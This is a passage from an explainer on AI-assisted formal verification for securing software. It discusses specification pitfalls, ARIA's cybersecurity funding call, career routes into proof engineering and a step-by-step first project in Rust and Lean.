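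Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, replied that recovering specifications from old code "won't matter much in the long term". His example is the control software for one process in a nuclear power plant, where the engineers who understood the original requirements have left. He thinks trying to reconstruct those requirements is a mistake, and that AI should instead redesign the whole plant around a simpler specification tied to the goal of producing electricity safely.

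Chlipala gives the technical reason in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*. Suppose an application's developers assume that reading the 101st item of a 100-item list returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's developers treat such a read as an error after which anything may happen. Each team can prove its own part correct under its own assumption, yet the compiler may delete the application's safety checks. If the teams try to prove the application and compiler correct together, the proof fails, because the application relies on a default value that the compiler doesn't guarantee. Once a joint proof succeeds, people have to trust only the specification at the top, which describes what the whole system should do, and the one at the bottom, which describes the hardware. Any remaining mistakes in between can't affect the property at the top. Chlipala and his colleagues have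 built an internet-connected lightbulb controller this way, with one proof covering everything from the application to the processor design.

The hospital network partly supports Chlipala's view. If engineers try to prove that a stolen laptop can't reach any device on the network 30 seconds after its removal from the list, the proof fails because the file server uses an old copy of the list. But the engineers discover this gap only if someone thought to write the specification about the network rather than the controller. Chlipala accepts that top-level specifications will stay hard to get right, and "producing electricity safely" is much harder to define than the behaviour of a lightbulb.

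The two are also talking about different periods. Von Hippel is worried about attacks in the next few years, and operators who take months to install a patch won't rebuild a power plant in that time. He is more convincing about old systems in the near term.

But he overstates how often the problem arises. Engineers don't need to search old emails to know that a program shouldn't read memory it has no right to, which is how OSS-Verify could prove properties of existing libraries. Another commenter on his post argued that engineers can also find easy specifications by choosing the right boundary. For a sandbox, which confines a program, the rule could be that the program can't write to any file outside it. Von Hippel answered that AI companies want sandboxed models to browse the web, which this rule would have to forbid. His answer is fair for those companies, but many programs don't need the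 web.

The same commenter suggested proving that a secured version of a program behaves like the old one on almost all inputs, using the old program as most of the specification. This preserves behaviour nobody wrote down, but also bugs. A specification copied from OpenSSL in 2013 would have required the Heartbleed leak unless someone had recognised it as a mistake.

### Finding gaps before attackers do

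Atlas Computing has put much of its effort into tools for this job. Shaowei Lin presented its early plans in the talk *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* (2024). In 2025 Lin, Miyazono and Windham published *A Toolchain for AI-Assisted Code Specification, Synthesis and Verification*, in which AI helps to write the specification as well as the code and the proof. On a Foresight Institute page, Miyazono suggests helping people write specifications with software that groups the states a program can reach, so that a person could separate intended behaviour from unintended. These ideas are reasonable, but their backers have yet to show that such tools catch mistakes in the specifications of real systems.

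Related work at Microsoft Research has more evidence behind it. In *Intent Formalization*, Shuvendu Lahiri (2026) proposes that AI should translate what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. For example, a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, where a user can tell at a glance which output is right. An administrator of a network with thousands of devices may not be able to tell.

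Engineers can also test a specification against deliberately altered outputs. Lahiri starts from examples of inputs with correct outputs. The specification should accept every correct output and reject altered versions of it. The share of altered outputs that it rejects measures how complete it is. In one case, expert reviewers rated as "strong" a specification that GPT-4 had written for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An automated check found that an empty result always passes, which is the same mistake as with the controller that admits nobody.

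For the hospital, engineers would write broken controllers and check that the specification rules each one out. A controller that turns everyone away would immediately expose the flaw in the one-clause version. Engineers would find the five-minute gap only if someone thought of delivering the list late. Lahiri stresses that the planted errors have to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. AI could produce thousands of broken controllers with little effort, including some that no engineer would have thought of, so this method should improve as models do.

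Reusing specifications would spread the work of getting them right across many programs. Von Hippel's funding post recommends libraries of reusable specifications and credits the idea to Miyazono. But *How to Solve Secure Program Synthesis*, which the two wrote with Simon Henniger and Quinn Dougherty, says in a footnote that promises of this kind are "in general misleading". They argue that a property has to refer to what a particular program does, so it rarely applies to another.

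Both views can be right, because some programs do the same job everywhere while others depend on local rules. Lahiri describes a system called 3DGen, in which AI agents turned the written standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications, and a separate tool then generated provably correct code for reading those formats. Anyone who handles the same formats can reuse the specifications. No standard sets who may join a hospital's network or how quickly a stolen laptop must lose access, so each hospital will have to work out those rules itself.

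## Who is suited to this work, and how do they get into it?

AI can now write many of the proofs, but people still have to decide what software should do, choose which programs to secure, and persuade their owners to install the verified versions. Career advisers have done little research on this work. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on high-impact careers, lists it as "sometimes recommended — under-researched". Its staff interviewed several experts and spent at least half a day reading existing advice, and they warn that their conclusions are not fully considered.

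### How strong is the career case?

80,000 Hours hopes that proof assistants could help solve parts of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Useful specifications already exist for ordinary software, so proofs about it are little affected by the old objection that nobody knows how to write a specification for a safe AI.

Another objection is that companies may ignore a specialist's method even if it is excellent. The need for such methods has also been questioned. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, wrote in 1995 that the world did not suffer much from the kind of problem his field had set out to solve. AI-driven attacks make that less true today, but adoption is still slow.

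The other objection is that many people who would be good at verification could also research AI systems directly. That research might change what a powerful model tries to do, whereas a verified firewall only limits the damage. This objection is strong for a mathematician who could do either job well, but weak for someone who has spent ten years securing power-station networks and has no interest in training models. Some projects also serve both aims, since verified software can confine AI agents.

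*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts ranked formal verification ninth in their top ten for importance, and it was not among the six most cost-effective priorities. But the item they ranked covered only provable mechanisms that stop an AI from taking specific dangerous actions, such as sending out data without permission. Using AI to write more secure code came fifth. Neither rank is strong evidence about the value of verifying a water plant's firewall.

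Verification is also less neglected than it was. Microsoft pays for proofs about its own cryptography, Amazon and Apple have formal-methods teams, and several start-ups sell AI provers. Someone who joins one of these companies may do work that another engineer would have done. The gaps are in software that no customer is paying to have verified. In *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, von Hippel points to industrial control systems and the software used by small banks and hospitals, where the makers have too little incentive to improve security.

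### What are the jobs?

Proof engineers increasingly direct AI agents instead of writing every proof by hand. They split a program into parts, state what each part must do, and work out why a prover is stuck. Galois' *AI + formal methods* describes projects at the company, a long-established employer, including rewriting C programs in Rust step by step and generating parsers that read data safely.

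Specification writers need to know both an industry and the mathematics. Galois uses AI to turn policies, documentation and vulnerability reports into formal specifications for networks, but someone who has run a network is better placed to judge whether those specifications describe what its operators need. In a small team, specification writing will probably be part of someone's job rather than a separate post.

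Tool builders write the translators, libraries and checkers that everyone else uses. Von Hippel wants formal descriptions of compiled code for every chip, and bridges between proof assistants. He would not fund better model checkers for existing languages. Researchers valued model checkers for being fully automatic because human labour was expensive, and he expects AI to make that advantage much smaller.

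Other people attack verified systems, start organisations to get them adopted, or arrange training and funding. Von Hippel thinks a funder would struggle to hire someone to lead its spending on formal methods. Many senior researchers are sceptical of AI, while newer professors would have to step away from the work that earns them tenure. This creates an opportunity for a good organiser who knows enough about the technology to tell useful proposals from those that only look impressive.

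### ARIA's cybersecurity call

ARIA's £20m call shows how these jobs fit together. Each project gets about £2.5–3.5m, mostly to pay for computing and a team of two to four people. The teams work in eight-week cycles:

- For six weeks, they build a component and verify it against a stated specification and threat model.
- In the seventh week, an independent red team, which has been able to watch the work throughout, tries to break it and reports what happened.
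- In the eighth, the builders study the report and agree on the next target with ARIA.

One of ARIA's example targets resembles the hospital's network controller. A team would build a program that tells each device which others it may reach, then prove that the program follows the access policy as devices join, change keys and lose authorisation. The red team might take over one device and try to use out-of-date settings to reach the others.

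ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, on average. Seven cycles at that rate would cost £1.4m, nearly half of a £3m grant, so getting good results from AI agents without wasting money is a large part of the job. ARIA also looks for people who have delivered substantial systems, understand formal methods in depth, and can judge which security claims would matter in practice. Few people have all of these skills, but a team of four can cover them. A project that produces only tools, or a prototype with no plausible route into use, doesn't qualify.

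The red team has a budget of £2–3m and must attack every team's work in the same week. ARIA ruled out penetration-testing firms with no real engagement with formal methods, which makes sense because the attackers have to be able to read specifications.

ARIA planned to fund three to six teams of builders but now counts eight cybersecurity projects. Its programme page doesn't name them, but mentions protecting code on millions of Android devices as one aim. Donaldson describes one project that has announced its funding, Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL.

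Keystone targets the software that runs large language models for many users at once. A flaw there could let an attacker shut down the service or see another customer's data. The software has an unusually clear specification, because a language model computes its next token (roughly, the next piece of a word) as a defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. Fast implementations take shortcuts, such as reusing earlier work when two requests begin with the same text. The team wants to prove that software with these shortcuts still computes the same function. Such a proof would not show that the model's answers are true or harmless.

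In November 2026 ARIA was still accepting proposals on a rolling basis but had not confirmed the next deadline. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, the previous cut-off was 31 October, and later proposals roll into the next quarterly review. Most of the work normally has to take place in the UK. New applicants have reason to be cautious, because eight grants of even £2.5m would use up the whole £20m, and ARIA warns that it may make no awards in a given round. Projects also end in November 2027, so late starters get fewer cycles. People without a team can register on ARIA's teaming platform to find one.

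### Ways in

A PhD is the slowest route and probably gives the best training. Chlipala argues that university groups are good at building tools for securing systems and at training students to do that work. He would bet that individual US research groups now produce more very well-trained people than all AI safety fellowships combined. He gave no figures, and he leads such a group and was inviting funders to contact him. But von Hippel, who helped create a fellowship, agreed that no other institution matches the PhD for producing skilled researchers.

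Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 may not finish until the early 2030s, when both the tools and the attacks will look very different, so a PhD suits a student who wants to do research anyway. Students looking for a supervisor in Britain could start with the groups ARIA has funded at Oxford, Edinburgh and University College London, though many of them work on mathematical modelling rather than proofs about software.

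Experienced software engineers and security specialists will usually do better to look for a job. Von Hippel thinks established employers such as Galois, the research institute SRI and Amazon's automated-reasoning team are not very enthusiastic about AI, while start-ups such as Theorem, Harmonic and Math, Inc. are keener but may have less experience. This is one person's impression, and Galois' own list of AI projects suggests the gap in enthusiasm is closing. A beginner who needs teaching is probably better off with experienced colleagues.

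Finding a junior post may be the hard part. Microsoft's account of its SymCrypt proofs has six authors, five of whom have "senior" or "principal" in their job titles. That is weak evidence about hiring, but it suggests a newcomer will need finished work to show.

Security specialists already know how attackers think and mainly need to learn to read specifications and proofs. A mathematician who knows Lean well may still have to learn how operating systems and networks fail. Von Hippel describes mathematical proofs as deep, universal arguments from few axioms, whereas proofs for cybersecurity tend to be wide, shallow and specific to one system. Formal-methods researchers have the least to learn, since they mostly lack practice in directing AI agents.

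Fellowships are a shorter option. Apart, an AI safety organisation, has one on secure program synthesis, which means generating programs together with evidence that they are secure. Von Hippel co-created it, and applicants should check with Apart when it next takes people. He has also proposed several programmes that he wants philanthropists to pay for:

- an international fellowship with sites on several continents;
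- a summer school to teach formal-methods researchers about AI;
- an online bootcamp of two to three months for software engineers;
- a scheme that would send three or four verification engineers to a company or city that asked for help.

Nobody should plan a career around these until someone funds them.

### Which skills will last?

Donaldson had no experience of Lean when he used it to prove a theorem about randomly generated data. With AI's help he made very rapid progress on a sizeable proof. He had a long background in formal methods, so a complete beginner should expect to be slower, but his experience suggests that not knowing a particular proof assistant is no longer much of a barrier.

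He doesn't expect AI to help people much in developing deep expertise, because "learning often comes from being lost for a while". He suspects that people who ask a model every time they get stuck will progress faster at first but end up understanding less. He predicts fewer deep experts and many more people who know enough to be effective. If he is right, deep experts will be scarce just as more software comes to depend on definitions that somebody has to check. It seems sensible to do some proofs without help, even though an AI would finish them sooner.

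Skill at writing long, routine proofs and at adjusting annotations so that an automatic solver succeeds will probably lose its value first. The ability to read a formal statement and notice what it leaves out should stay valuable for longer. Von Hippel expects novices to struggle most with telling valuable assurance from "proofslop", his word for worthless machine-made proofs.

AI will get better at drafting specifications too, but people will still have to make choices like the one about the hospital's 30-second rule. It should therefore remain valuable to know how a hospital or power station really runs and to have the trust of the people who run it.

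### A first project

The message routine with the two-byte length header makes a good first project. The steps below follow the route from Rust to Lean that Klaus and colleagues used for cryptographic code, but on a much smaller scale. They should take about four weeks part-time.

1. Learn enough Lean to prove a few simple facts about lists without AI. Spend the first week on this.
2. Write the routine in Rust as one short function that takes a message and returns either the reply or a rejection. Describe in plain English what it must do and what an attacker can send.
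3. Translate it into Lean with Charon and Aeneas, a pair of tools made for this. They can't handle every feature of Rust. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* recommends rewriting the mathematical core as a small separate program if the translation fails. The proof is then about the rewritten version, so note any differences.
4. Write the specification in Lean by hand. Safe Rust already stops a program that tries to read past the end of its data, so the proof should add that the routine never crashes and always gives the right reply.
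5. Write a version that rejects every message and another that never checks the length. If either meets the specification, fix the specification.
6. Ask an AI agent for the proof, but don't let it change the Rust code or the specification. Then check the result for extra axioms and for the word "sorry", which marks a gap in a Lean proof.
7. Change the header from two bytes to four, and record how long it takes to update the specification and the proof.
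8. Publish everything, with a list of what the proof takes on trust, and ask someone to break it.

An ordinary AI subscription should be enough, since Hickey's much larger project used consumer subscriptions.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. The three-line specification for this routine assumes that every message has a header, but an attacker can send a single byte, and code that then tries to read two header bytes will crash. A careless prover might avoid this by assuming that every message has at least two bytes, and the checker would accept the proof even though it doesn't cover the attack.

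Someone who enjoys finding that case, and then arguing about what the routine should do with it, will probably like the work. Patience also helps, because Donaldson warns that people using a proof assistant never know how close they are to the end. Someone who enjoys only the search for a proof is a poorer fit, since AI is taking over that part. Donaldson moved to fuzzing partly for the thrill of finding real bugs that developers quickly fixed, and someone who wants to see results every week may be happier on a red team.
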